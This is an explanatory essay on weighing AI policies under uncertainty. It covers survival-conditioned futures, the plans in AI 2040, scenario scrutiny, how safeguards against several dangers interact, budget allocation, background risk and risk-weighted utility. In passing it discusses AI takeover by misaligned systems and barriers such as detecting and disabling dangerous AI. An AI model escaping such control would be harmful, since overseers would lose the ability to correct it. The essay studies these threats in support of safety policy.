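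Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the view that the value of the future is all or nothing. If that view were right, the problem would disappear, since an assessor could just count the good outcomes. But different groups may divide up the future's resources and use them well or badly, which would leave the total value somewhere in between. Uncertainty about morality and the facts also weakens the case for expecting only extremes.

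Estimating the quality of surviving worlds gets harder as survival becomes less likely. If survival is likely, most surviving worlds are recognisable continuations of this one, but if it is unlikely, something strange has probably happened in them, such as a coup carried out with AI, terrorist attacks on data centres, or a collapse that wiped out most technical knowledge. Present trends are then a poor guide, and the strange worlds have little in common with each other. A policy that shifts power from AI companies to governments might be excellent if humanity survived because governments were unusually sensible, but terrible if it survived because they blundered into a war that stopped AI development. The upheaval might also undo the policy. In some cases, though, survival could depend on one piece of luck in training an AI system that left everything else as it was.

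The futures in which humanity survives can differ from those in which action does the most to help it survive. Suppose that alignment, the task of giving AI the goals its developers intend, is easy in 10 percent of futures and hard in the rest. Humanity survives in 90 percent of the easy futures and 5 percent of the hard ones. The total chance of survival is then 13.5 percent, and alignment was easy in two thirds of the futures where humanity survives. Someone who wants to improve life after superintelligence arrives should plan mostly for those easy futures. But suppose extra safety research would raise the chance of survival by 2 percentage points in easy futures and 5 in hard ones. It would then add 0.2 points to the total chance through the easy futures and 4.5 through the hard ones, so a safety researcher should plan for hard alignment.

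### Plans for different levels of political will

*AI 2040* makes it possible to try the calculation on real estimates. It recommends Plan A but also describes less ambitious plans that the United States might follow. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the project's writers, of the chance that each plan avoids a takeover by AI with the wrong goals if the United States attempts it from early 2029. Five of the writers, including Lifland, also estimated how likely each plan is to happen. The last two columns below show the results of multiplying these figures, using the midpoint of each range.

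| Plan | Probability that it happens | Midpoint | Chance of avoiding takeover | Plan happens and there is no takeover | Overall gain if the plan becomes 5 points safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 9% | 72% | 6.5% | 0.45 points |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme | 8–15% | 11.5% | 50% | 5.8% | 0.58 points |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 16.5% | 45% | 7.4% | 0.83 points |
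| C: leading company spends its lead on safety | 10–20% | 15% | 40% | 6.0% | 0.75 points |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 37.5% | 25% | 9.4% | 1.88 points |

The midpoints add up to 89.5 percent, and the remainder covers other courses, including an indefinite halt. Racing is the most dangerous plan in the table, but it is so likely that it accounts for more of the futures without a takeover than any other plan. A given improvement in safety also does the most good there. To do as much good as work on Plan D, work that helps only under Plan A has to improve safety by about four times as many percentage points. The factor is almost 17 for someone who puts Plan A at 3 percent and Plan D at 50 percent, and less than 2 for someone who puts them at 15 and 25 percent.

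People with political influence can also change which plan happens. Moving 5 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A adds 0.05 × (72 − 25) = 2.35 points, somewhat more than making the race 5 points safer. This assumes that Plan A would work as well when extra lobbying brought it about as when governments were already keen on it. Governments that had to be lobbied might well carry it out less carefully.

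These figures don't measure how many points a year of work would add under each plan, and ranking the plans by that could reverse the order. Safety research may achieve more during a slowdown, when there is time to use the results. Lifland is also "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D.

Comparing the plans only by takeover risk understates the advantage of the slowdown, because here too the futures without a takeover differ in quality. Lifland gives Plan A a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future and Plan D a 10 percent chance. If a great future requires avoiding a takeover, then 58 percent of the takeover-free futures under Plan A are great, compared with 40 percent under Plan D.

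*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by another of the project's writers, puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent under a well-executed ten-year version of Plan A, 50 percent under a crude ten-year cap on computing power, and 20 percent under Plan D. The 95 percent applies only if Plan A is carried out well for the full ten years, and the same post cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within that time. If a breakdown returned the world to Plan D's prospects, attempting Plan A would give a 57.5 percent chance of a great future (0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 20). The true figure could be lower, since the post warns that computing power built up during the slowdown might make a renewed race faster and more dangerous.

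### Writing a scenario out

Percentages like these don't show whether a plan makes sense. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends a test it calls scenario scrutiny. The advocate of a policy writes a plausible, concrete story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether anyone in the story is passing up an obvious advantage. According to the group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, many proposals fail this test.

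Some proposals, such as "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI, sound good but turn out to have no content when their supporters have to describe who would do what. Others rest on a bad analogy. Retraining programmes helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but an AI that can do all office work may soon be able to do the jobs that people retrain for. Plans to beat China to advanced AI often leave out what the United States would do with a lead of perhaps a year. A treaty may look stable only because its supporters forgot that the parties have reasons to cheat.

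The project's writers caught one of their own mistakes this way. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before AI reached superhuman skill at programming. They realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. That also changed what they think governments should do now.

Legal liability for AI companies shows the limits of the test. In the AI Futures Project's example, an American company has an AI system that speeds up its research fiftyfold, can't tell whether the system is safe, and has a Chinese rival two months behind. The threat of lawsuits hardly affects what happens next. A supporter of liability can answer that it is meant for a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI while the courts still work. The project accepts this answer, but asks how likely a scenario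 where liability helps is, and how much the supporter had to change the expected future to get there.

A story can only show that a policy would help in at least one possible future. This is an easy test to pass, and the project compares passing it to submitting a blueprint when bidding for a building contract, which is necessary but not enough to win the job. To rank two policies that both pass, an assessor needs the probability of each story and the policies' effects in all the futures that nobody wrote down. Failing the test is more informative, because if competent people who favour a policy can't write one believable story in which it works, its expected benefit is probably small.

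Detail makes a scenario's probability harder to judge. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that his team meant its earlier scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that plausibility trades off against detail. Each added event makes a story less likely to come true, but vivid stories are easier to imagine and so tend to seem more likely. The project addresses this by writing many scenarios that start from different conditions.

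Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, recommends scenario planning because neither AI experts nor experienced forecasters have predicted AI developments reliably. The planner chooses a few important uncertainties, combines their possible values into a grid, and checks how each strategy performs in every cell. For example, three levels of alignment difficulty and three arrival dates for human-level AI make nine cells. Considering the uncertainties together can reveal how they interact; an early arrival, for instance, may be bad in general but welcome if alignment is easy.

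The grids soon become unmanageable. In their study of European competition law, Hua and Belfield had 486 possible combinations of variables, so they examined most of the variables one at a time. Kilian and colleagues had more than 15 million combinations and used an expert survey and a computer method to reduce them to four. Those four describe what experts expect, so they are only as reliable as expert forecasts, which scenario planning was supposed to avoid relying on.

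Convergence Analysis acknowledges that even with a manageable grid, most strategies will work in some cells and fail in others, and the planner then has to decide which cells are more likely. Counting the cells where each strategy does better is no substitute for estimating their probabilities. Suppose one strategy is better by 10 units in six of the nine cells, and its rival is better by 10 in the other three. If the six cells have a combined probability of 30 percent, the rival is ahead in expectation by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 units. The count also depends on how the planner draws the grid. Splitting "human-level AI in about five years" into "three years" and "seven years" adds three cells without making an early arrival any more likely.

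## Several dangers at once: why the values of separate safeguards do not add up

Each cell of a planner's grid is a separate future, so an assessor who knows the cells' probabilities can add up a strategy's gains across them. The values of safeguards against different dangers can't be added this way, because two dangers can occur in the same future. If either danger alone would kill everyone, a safeguard against one achieves nothing in that future unless something also stops the other.

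Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers: an AI takeover, with a 20 percent chance of causing extinction, and an engineered pandemic, with a 50 percent chance. Humanity survives only if it escapes both, so its chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent. Preventing the takeover raises this to 50 percent, a gain of 10 points. Preventing the pandemic raises it to 80 percent, a gain of 40. Preventing both makes survival certain, a gain of 60, although the separate gains add up to only 50.

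| What would strike without safeguards | Probability | Gain from preventing takeover only | Gain from preventing pandemic only | Gain from preventing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takeover only | 10% | 10 points | 0 | 10 points |
| Pandemic only | 40% | 0 | 40 points | 40 points |
| Both | 10% | 0 | 0 | 10 points |
| Total | 100% | 10 points | 40 points | 60 points |

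The missing 10 points come from the last scenario, where neither safeguard helps without the other. An assessor who assesses complete scenarios counts those points correctly.

Suppose that a different agency works on each danger, and that each reports how much its safeguard adds. If both agencies assume that the other does nothing, they report 10 and 40 points, which sum to less than the safeguards' combined value. If both assume that the other succeeds, they report 20 and 50, which sum to more. The value of the takeover safeguard therefore depends on what will be done about the pandemic.

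This can change what a government should do. Suppose the money for the takeover safeguard could do as much good elsewhere as 15 points of survival, and the money for the pandemic safeguard as much as 42. Alone, the takeover safeguard adds only 10 points and the pandemic safeguard only 40, so a government that assesses them one at a time will reject both. Together they add 60 points, which is more than the equivalent of 57 that the money could achieve elsewhere, so the government should fund both.

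The example assumes that each safeguard costs the same whether or not humanity survives. If each safeguard instead takes a fixed share of what survivors have, and its cost matters only to them, testing each one separately gives the right answer. The same was true for the person deciding what to pay for protection from AI when a pandemic might kill them anyway.

### Dangers that tend to strike together

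If two dangers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the probability that both would strike is q, then preventing only the first gains p₁ − q, preventing only the second gains p₂ − q, and preventing both gains p₁ + p₂ − q. The joint gain therefore always exceeds the sum of the separate gains by q, which depends on how the dangers are correlated.

| How the dangers are related | Chance that both strike | Survival without safeguards | Gain from preventing takeover | Gain from preventing pandemic | Gain from preventing both |
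|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never strike together | 0% | 30% | 20 points | 50 points | 70 points |
| Independent | 10% | 40% | 10 points | 40 points | 60 points |
| Takeover strikes only where the pandemic does | 20% | 50% | 0 | 30 points | 50 points |

Positive correlation between the dangers makes survival more likely overall but makes a safeguard against any one of them less useful. Negative correlation has the opposite effects. When the dangers never coincide, the gains from separate safeguards add up.

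The philosopher Toby Ord discusses these effects in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's long-term future. He expects most pairs of existential risks to be somewhat positively correlated, and suggests assuming independence first, then checking whether the conclusions still hold under perfect positive or negative correlation. The check matters a great deal here, because the takeover safeguard adds between 0 and 20 points depending on the correlation.

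The table assumes that each safeguard affects only one danger. Where dangers share a cause, a single policy may be able to reduce them all by addressing that cause. If reckless competition between companies causes both the takeover and the pandemic, a rule that ends the competition could gain all 50 points in the last row, while a technical fix for takeover alone would gain nothing. Ord likewise distinguishes direct risks from risk factors, such as a war between great powers, which may not destroy humanity but would make it more vulnerable to other dangers. A list of safeguards sorted by danger would undervalue a policy that prevents such a war, because the policy's benefits are spread over many entries.

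Ord measures the importance of a risk by how much it contributes to the total risk. In the independent case, the pandemic is two and a half times as likely as the takeover but contributes four times as much, 40 percentage points against 10. *A Critique of The Precipice*, a post about Ord's book, uses the simpler ratio of probabilities. In a hypothetical example where AI has a one in six chance of causing extinction and asteroids have a one in 100,000 chance, it puts the value of eliminating the AI risk at at least 17,000 times that of eliminating the asteroid risk. If these were the only two dangers and were independent, the figure by Ord's measure would be 20,000, because preventing an asteroid impact does no good in the sixth of futures that AI destroys.

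The correction hardly matters when the probabilities are low. If the takeover and the pandemic had probabilities of 2 and 5 percent, preventing each alone would gain 1.9 and 4.9 percentage points, and preventing both would gain 6.9. Adding the separate gains would therefore understate the joint gain by only 0.1 points. This makes separate assessment a reasonable shortcut for someone who thinks extinction is unlikely, but a poor one for someone who thinks it is probable.

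### Dividing a budget between dangers

Few governments can remove a danger completely, so they also have to decide how to divide their money. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out the best division when dangers are independent and each dollar spent on a danger adds the same amount to the chance of surviving it. For each danger, the planner divides the current chance of surviving it by the amount the whole budget would add to that chance. The planner first funds the danger with the lowest ratio, until its ratio rises to match the next lowest, and then the two share what is left.

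Suppose the chance of escaping the takeover is 80 percent, the chance of escaping the pandemic is 50 percent, and the budget could add 15 percentage points to either. Dividing each chance by the possible gain gives 80/15 = 5.3 for the takeover and 50/15 = 3.3 for the pandemic. The lower ratio has priority, so the money goes to the pandemic first. Spending the whole budget there raises its ratio only to 4.3, so nothing goes to preventing the takeover. Overall survival is then 0.8 × 0.65 = 52 percent, compared with 0.875 × 0.575 = 50.3 percent for an even split and 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5 percent if everything goes to preventing the takeover.

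The worse danger deserves priority even when money achieves much less there. In an example from the paper, humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Raising the first figure to 9 percent is better than raising the second to 80 percent, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6 percent (0.09 × 0.4) rather than 3.2 percent (0.04 × 0.8).

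Most people don't find this intuitive. In the first experiment, 783 American participants each divided an imaginary $100 million among three dangers in six different problems. They knew how likely each disaster was and how far spending would reduce that probability, but they spread the money too evenly. They rightly favoured dangers that were cheap to reduce, but gave too little weight to how likely humanity already was to survive each one.

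In a forum post about the study, Elga suggests that advisers might show officials complete budgets, each labelled with the resulting overall risk, instead of a list of safeguards with the risk reduction per dollar for each. When a reader objected that real extinction risks are too small for the effect to matter, Elga agreed that the effect is modest if humanity has at least a 90 percent chance of surviving each danger. For example, if the chances of surviving two dangers are 90 and 99 percent, a small increase in the first chance is worth only 10 percent more than the same increase in the second.

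Ord's rule instead divides money among dangers in proportion to their contribution to total risk, provided they are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. The pandemic would then get four times as much as the takeover, rather than everything. Spreading money makes sense if the first dollars spent on a danger do the most good, which Elga and colleagues' model rules out by assumption. But *A Critique of The Precipice* traces Ord's rule to an article that offers it only as a conjecture. The critique also questions whether the dangers are equally tractable, since scientists understand pandemics much better than how an AI system might escape control.

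### Catastrophes that make people poorer

For catastrophes that leave survivors, the interaction can run the other way. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that a society may do best to leave some catastrophes alone even if averting each one on its own would be worth the cost. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, which is the largest share of its consumption that society would permanently give up to avert it. The cost is the share it would actually have to give up. A society facing only one catastrophe should avert it if willingness to pay exceeds the cost.

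Their simplest example has two catastrophes that will both strike at a known future date unless society averts them. Each halves consumption. Consumption is 1 today, and later it will be 1 if society averts both, 0.5 if it averts one and 0.25 if it averts neither. Averting each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption both today and later. The value of consuming an amount C is −1/C, so a loss lowers welfare more when people are already poor. Falling from 1 to 0.5 lowers welfare by 1 unit, while falling from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers it by 2.

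| | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would pay up to 40 percent of its consumption to avert either catastrophe while the other remained, so averting either one at a cost of 35 percent is worthwhile when judged separately. But the best choice is to avert exactly one. Once society has done so, it would pay at most 33 percent to avert the other, which is less than the cost, because that catastrophe would now strike people who are not already poor. For the same reason, society would pay at most 60 percent to avert both, rather than the 80 percent obtained by adding the separate figures.

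Martin and Pindyck's full model allows any number of kinds of catastrophe. Each kind occurs at random with a known average frequency, independently of the others, and can occur more than once. Each catastrophe permanently removes a random share of consumption, which otherwise grows steadily. The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. It was 2 in the example above, and economists usually put it between 2 and 5.

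To compare projects, the model converts each willingness to pay w and each cost τ into changes in welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

Society should then choose the set of projects with the highest score:

score = (1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)s)

Doing nothing scores 1. Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". The benefits add because averting each kind of catastrophe changes the same number in the welfare formula by a fixed amount, so the amounts for several catastrophes can be summed. The costs multiply because each project takes a share of what remains after the others are paid for.

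Suppose η is 2 and there are three catastrophes. Averting the first is worth 50 percent of consumption and costs 33.3 percent, which gives B = 1 and K = 0.5. Averting the second or third is worth 37.5 percent and costs 20 percent, which gives B = 0.6 and K = 0.25 for each.

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| First only | 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 |
| Second only | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 = 1.28 |
| First and second | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 = 1.39 |
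| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.34 = 1.37 |
| Second and third | 2.2 ÷ 1.56 = 1.41 |

Each of the three projects passes its own test, and doing all three is better than doing any one alone. The best plan, however, is to avert only the second and third catastrophes. A government that started with the most valuable project would avert the first catastrophe, add one of the others and stop at 1.39. It may have to compare every combination to be sure of finding the best set, and the number of combinations doubles with each catastrophe added to the list.

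Testing projects separately is sometimes safe. In this model, a project that fails when tested alone never belongs in the best set, and if η is 1, each project can be judged alone. Separate tests are also nearly right when the projects are small and few, but many small projects can add up to a large one. Suppose there are hundreds of minor catastrophes, and averting each is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. Society should avert about 17 of them if η is 2, and only 6 if η is 4.

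Martin and Pindyck also try the rule on rough estimates for seven catastrophes: a very deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Averting each one passes the test when assessed alone. If η is 2, society should avert all of them except climate change and earthquakes. If η is 4, it should avert all of them except bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Climate change joins the set because a higher η gives extreme losses more weight, and a climate catastrophe is rare but severe in their estimates. Martin and Pindyck call the inputs speculative and largely illustrative, and these estimates shouldn't guide climate policy. But the example shows that the best set can depend on a judgement about η that might never come up if each danger were assessed separately.

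### Does the second blow hurt more or less than the first?

In the extinction example, preventing the takeover became more valuable once the pandemic was gone, whereas in Martin and Pindyck's model, averting one catastrophe becomes less valuable once society has averted another. The results differ because extinction can happen only once, so a second fatal danger adds no harm, and stopping just one of the two saves nobody. But society can lose half of its consumption twice, and the second loss does more harm because people have already suffered the first.

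The lesson for AI policy therefore depends on whether the world could recover from the catastrophe. Cyberattacks that disable hospitals and power grids would leave a country less able to cope with a pandemic, so preventing either disaster is especially valuable while the other remains likely. When either of two disasters would kill everyone, preventing one is especially valuable if the other is unlikely. A government worried about extinction may therefore have to deal with several dangers to benefit much from dealing with any, while one worried about recoverable disasters may be right to choose among them.

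Martin and Pindyck include deaths, but they treat the death of a given share of the population as equivalent to losing at least five times that share of consumption. This makes sense only if the disaster leaves most people alive. Assessing a list of AI dangers that includes both recoverable disasters and extinction requires a model that distinguishes between them. For example, preventing a recession is worth less if everyone is likely to die before it starts.

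Expensive safeguards against extinction can also make each other less attractive. Paying for the first makes people poorer, so they feel the cost of the second more. But the first also makes the second more valuable, because the people the second saves are more likely to survive other dangers. The second becomes less attractive overall if the added burden of its cost outweighs this benefit.

### Dangers in later centuries

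Even a disaster that strikes later, like the asteroid in the discussion of discount rates, limits the value of escaping an AI catastrophe. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates of the value of preventing extinction often ignore this background risk.

One of Thorstad's examples comes from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the value of spending $250 billion on protection from biological catastrophes. They assumed that the spending would cut the risk by a hundredth of its current level, and that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years if no biological catastrophe occurred. With their highest estimates of the danger, saving a year of life cost between about 13 cents and $5. Thorstad keeps most of their assumptions but adds the other dangers. If the probability of biological extinction is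 0.5 percent per century, saving a year of life costs 50 cents when the total risk is 1 percent and $200 when it is 20 percent.

The total risk is 20 times as high in the second case, but the cost is 400 times as high. Humanity can then expect only a twentieth as many further centuries, so each rescue saves fewer people, and there are fewer centuries in which a rescue can happen. If the spending reduces the danger only in the present century, which Thorstad thinks is more realistic, the cost is $50 at a total risk of 1 percent and $1,000 at 20 percent. For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

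Oddly, this can make reducing risk worth less to a pessimist. In *High risk, low reward*, a longer paper, Thorstad uses a simple model, due to Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, the expected value of this century and all later ones. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v, which does not depend on r. Halving a 20 percent risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2 percent risk. Removing a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. One point is worth half a century if the risk is 2 percent, but a twentieth of a century if it is 20 percent.

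The usual reply is that the present is unusually dangerous. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, which the paper traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity faces high risk until it learns to handle its new technologies and is much safer afterwards. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.01 percent from then on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life instead of a tenth of one. But the benefit falls to 3 centuries if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, and back to a tenth of a century if it lasts 50.

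*High risk, low reward* doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Appeals to humanity's growing wisdom rarely explain where the wisdom will come from or how it will reduce risk so much. An economic argument, that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears, assumes that they will spend wisely and that consumption is the main source of danger. Many of the people most worried about extinction blame new technology instead, and technology meant for safety can be dangerous too. For instance, a device for deflecting asteroids could also direct one at Earth.

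These doubts may not defeat the reply. An assessor who gives the two-century version only a 10 percent chance of being true, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20 percent forever, still gets an expected value of about 16 centuries, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. To avoid this conclusion, the assessor has to give the hypothesis a tiny probability or reject expected value for long shots.

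The paper also sets aside the version of the hypothesis that matters most for AI, in which advanced AI itself ends the dangerous period. In the extinction example, preventing a takeover raised the chance of survival by 10 points because the pandemic risk stayed the same. If a well-controlled AI also halved the pandemic risk, the chance of survival would rise from 40 to 75 percent, a gain of 35 points. The value of controlling AI therefore depends heavily on what people then use it for.

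High background risk might also make people less willing to act. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which people who come to believe that extinction is more likely become more impatient, so they value future benefits less, including the benefits of preventing extinction. This could create a vicious circle, because a society in growing danger would find it harder to justify spending to reduce it. In the model, a rise in perceived extinction risk increases the impatience of purely selfish people as much as an equal rise in their own risk of dying would, and it affects other people at least as much.

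### Several chances to stop one danger

So far, humanity has had to escape every danger to survive. But when several barriers protect against a single danger, one of them may be enough. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity could avoid being destroyed by AI. Technical obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research that would make it so. If neither happens, powerful AI systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

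In this model, AI destroys humanity only if all four barriers fail. The probability of doom is the probability that the first fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of these four probabilities is 50 percent, the probability of doom is about 6 percent, and if each is 90 percent, it is about 66 percent. Someone can therefore be pessimistic about every barrier and still give humanity a reasonable chance of survival.

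Improving one barrier makes the others less important. Suppose doom requires four barriers to fail, each with a 50 percent chance of failing. Halving one barrier's chance of failure cuts the probability of doom by 3.1 percentage points, from 6.25 to 3.1 percent. Doing the same for a second barrier cuts it by only another 1.6 points. If two research groups each took credit for 3.1 points, they would overstate their joint achievement. Two groups working on separate dangers, each fatal on its own, would understate theirs if each assumed that the other danger remained.

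Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities gives the chance that all of them fail only if each probability is conditional on the earlier barriers having failed. If competition leads companies to neglect both their systems' goals and the means of switching the systems off, those two barriers will tend to fail together. If two barriers each fail half the time, but always together, having both protects no better than having one.

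Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects that one successful barrier may not be enough. The model suits what *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* calls a decisive risk, a sudden disaster caused by agents with central control over some powerful means of destruction. Other risks accumulate gradually. AI systems of moderate ability could spread through the economy, government and the armed forces, and weaken them until a shock causes a collapse. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen without any single bank causing it. A technical obstacle that stops AI from becoming extremely powerful would not prevent such a collapse.

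The accumulating danger then has to be counted separately. Suppose the four barriers leave a 6.25 percent chance of doom, and gradual weakening has an independent 5 percent chance of causing it regardless of which barriers hold. The total is 1 − 0.9375 × 0.95, or about 11 percent. Perfect barriers against a takeover would reduce that total only to 5 percent.

Accidents may also give less protection than the model suggests. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban on dangerous AI. Vredenburgh replies that a system under growing strain can absorb shocks until it is close to breaking, as banks with shrinking reserves did before the financial crisis. There may be no useful warning, so governments would have to monitor resilience directly, as central banks now do with stress tests.

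The value of a barrier also depends on how long it has to hold. In response to a critic who is more optimistic about AI's goals, Cappelen and colleagues write that they are considering possible failures over thousands of years. A barrier with a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year has a 63 percent chance of failing within a thousand years. The same barrier may therefore look almost perfect to a company planning its next release but weak to someone concerned with humanity's long-term survival.

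### Accepting risks one at a time or all together

Companies and regulators usually can't calculate the combined effect of every safeguard, so they often set a limit on risk and check whether a system stays below it. The result can depend on how they divide the risk. Suppose a company accepts any danger with a probability below 1 percent. If it lists loss of control as one danger with a probability of 5 percent, the system fails. If it lists ten mutually exclusive ways of losing control, each with a probability of 0.5 percent, every entry passes, although the total probability of losing control is still 5 percent.

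A company may split a danger into many small entries without intending to cheat, simply because a conscientious analyst describes it in more detail. Risk matrices, which rate each entry by likelihood and severity on a coloured grid, are open to the same problem, because ten entries can each stay green even if their combined risk would merit a red rating. Matrices can also be unreliable for single entries. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

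Decisions, like dangers, can be assessed separately or together. Vredenburgh, drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, applies this point to the precautionary principle, which roughly tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Each slightly more capable AI system may add too little risk to trigger the principle, while many releases together may add enough. For example, if each release has an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, fifty releases have a combined chance of about 5 percent. Vredenburgh finds nothing in the principle itself that settles whether to apply it to each release or to all of them together.

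A limit on total risk removes the advantage of splitting dangers into smaller entries. Companies could also split up their releases, so the limit has to cover all releases over a period, possibly including those of other companies. But a limit on the total doesn't determine which danger to reduce, and the total is hard to estimate when nobody knows how the dangers are correlated. Separate limits are easier to check and can reveal a neglected danger. One way to use both is to set a total limit and divide it among the dangers, so that anyone who splits an entry has to split its share too.

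The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define risk tiers, or in some cases other criteria, for each systemic risk they identify. They must then explain how they will use these to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. But the Code leaves companies to work out how to combine the separate tiers into an overall judgement. This is difficult because the tiers have to be defined by what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Capabilities can't be added or multiplied like probabilities, so the company must also estimate how likely each capability is to lead to a catastrophe and how often the catastrophes would coincide.

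Developers' own frameworks have mostly treated each danger separately. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and ties safeguards to the threshold a model reaches. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise defines critical capability levels for each area. A company can use such thresholds to decide when it needs a particular safeguard. But a model could stay just below every threshold and still carry a higher total risk than a model that crosses one and is harmless in every other respect.

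## Risk aversion about the world and about one's own contribution

A limit on total risk doesn't rank two policies that both stay under it. Expected value does, but it gives the worst scenarios no special weight. Many people would give up more than 1 unit to remove a 1 percent chance of losing 100 units.

Economists usually explain such caution by saying that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. This explanation fits money better than lives, since the millionth life saved seems to matter as much as the first. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends another explanation, risk-weighted expected utility. A cautious person may value each outcome as other people do, but give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case.

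### Bold and Cautious

To apply Buchak's method, list an option's possible outcomes from worst to best. Start with the value of the worst, which the person is sure to get at the very least. Then, for each step up the list, add the size of the improvement times a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much:

value = v₁ + r(p₂) × (v₂ − v₁) + r(p₃) × (v₃ − v₂) + …

Here v₁ is the worst outcome, v₂ is the next worst, and p₂ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as v₂. The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is expected value. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious, and an even chance of 10 units or nothing is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 instead of 5. With this function, an option is worth what a person would get on average by trying it twice independently and keeping the worse result.

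Suppose a government with this attitude has to choose between two policies, Cautious and Bold. Scenarios a and b each have a probability of 0.1, and scenario c has a probability of 0.8. Cautious yields 6 units in each of a and b. Bold yields nothing in a and 14 units in b. In c, the two policies have the same outcome.

If that shared outcome is 14, Cautious guarantees 6 and gives a 0.8 chance of 8 more, so it is worth 6 + 0.8² × 8 = 11.12. Bold guarantees 0 and gives a 0.9 chance of 14, so it is worth 0.9² × 14 = 11.34, and the government prefers Bold. If the shared outcome is 0, Cautious is worth 0.2² × 6 = 0.24 and Bold is worth 0.1² × 14 = 0.14, so the government prefers Cautious.

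| Outcome in c under either policy | Cautious, risk-weighted | Bold, risk-weighted | Cautious, expected value | Bold, expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 11.12 | 11.34 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.94 | 6 | 6.2 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Expected value favours Bold by 0.2 every time. The risk-weighted ranking varies because the weight of a 10-point change in probability depends on the starting probability. When c yields 14, choosing Bold raises the chance of getting 14 from 80 to 90 percent and lowers the chance of getting at least 6 from 100 to 90. These changes have similar weights (0.17 and 0.19), and the step from 6 to 14 is larger than the step from 0 to 6, so Bold ranks higher. When c yields 0, Bold raises the chance of 14 from 0 to 10 percent and lowers the chance of at least 6 from 20 to 10. The loss now has three times the weight of the gain, so Bold ranks lower.

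The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known preferences of this kind in 1953. Many people prefer a million dollars for certain to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of 1 million, a 10 percent chance of 5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of 5 million to an 11 percent chance of 1 million. But the two choices differ only in the payoff that both options share with 89 percent probability, which is a million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

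No way of assigning values to the sums of money makes both choices maximise expected value, because the part that the two options share cancels out. Buchak's method allows both choices. If 5 million is worth twice as much as 1 million and r(p) = p², the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.9901, while in the second problem the chance of 5 million is worth 0.02 and the chance of 1 million 0.0121. The shared million matters because it makes the safe option a guarantee. Cautious also becomes a guarantee when c yields 6, which is where its lead is largest.

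### Is this kind of caution reasonable?

The best argument for risk-averse preferences is that a guarantee is a real feature of an option, even though no single scenario contains it. An assessor who goes through the scenarios one by one will therefore miss it. Humanity can't repeat its first encounter with a dangerous technology, so the objection that gains and losses average out in the long run has little force.

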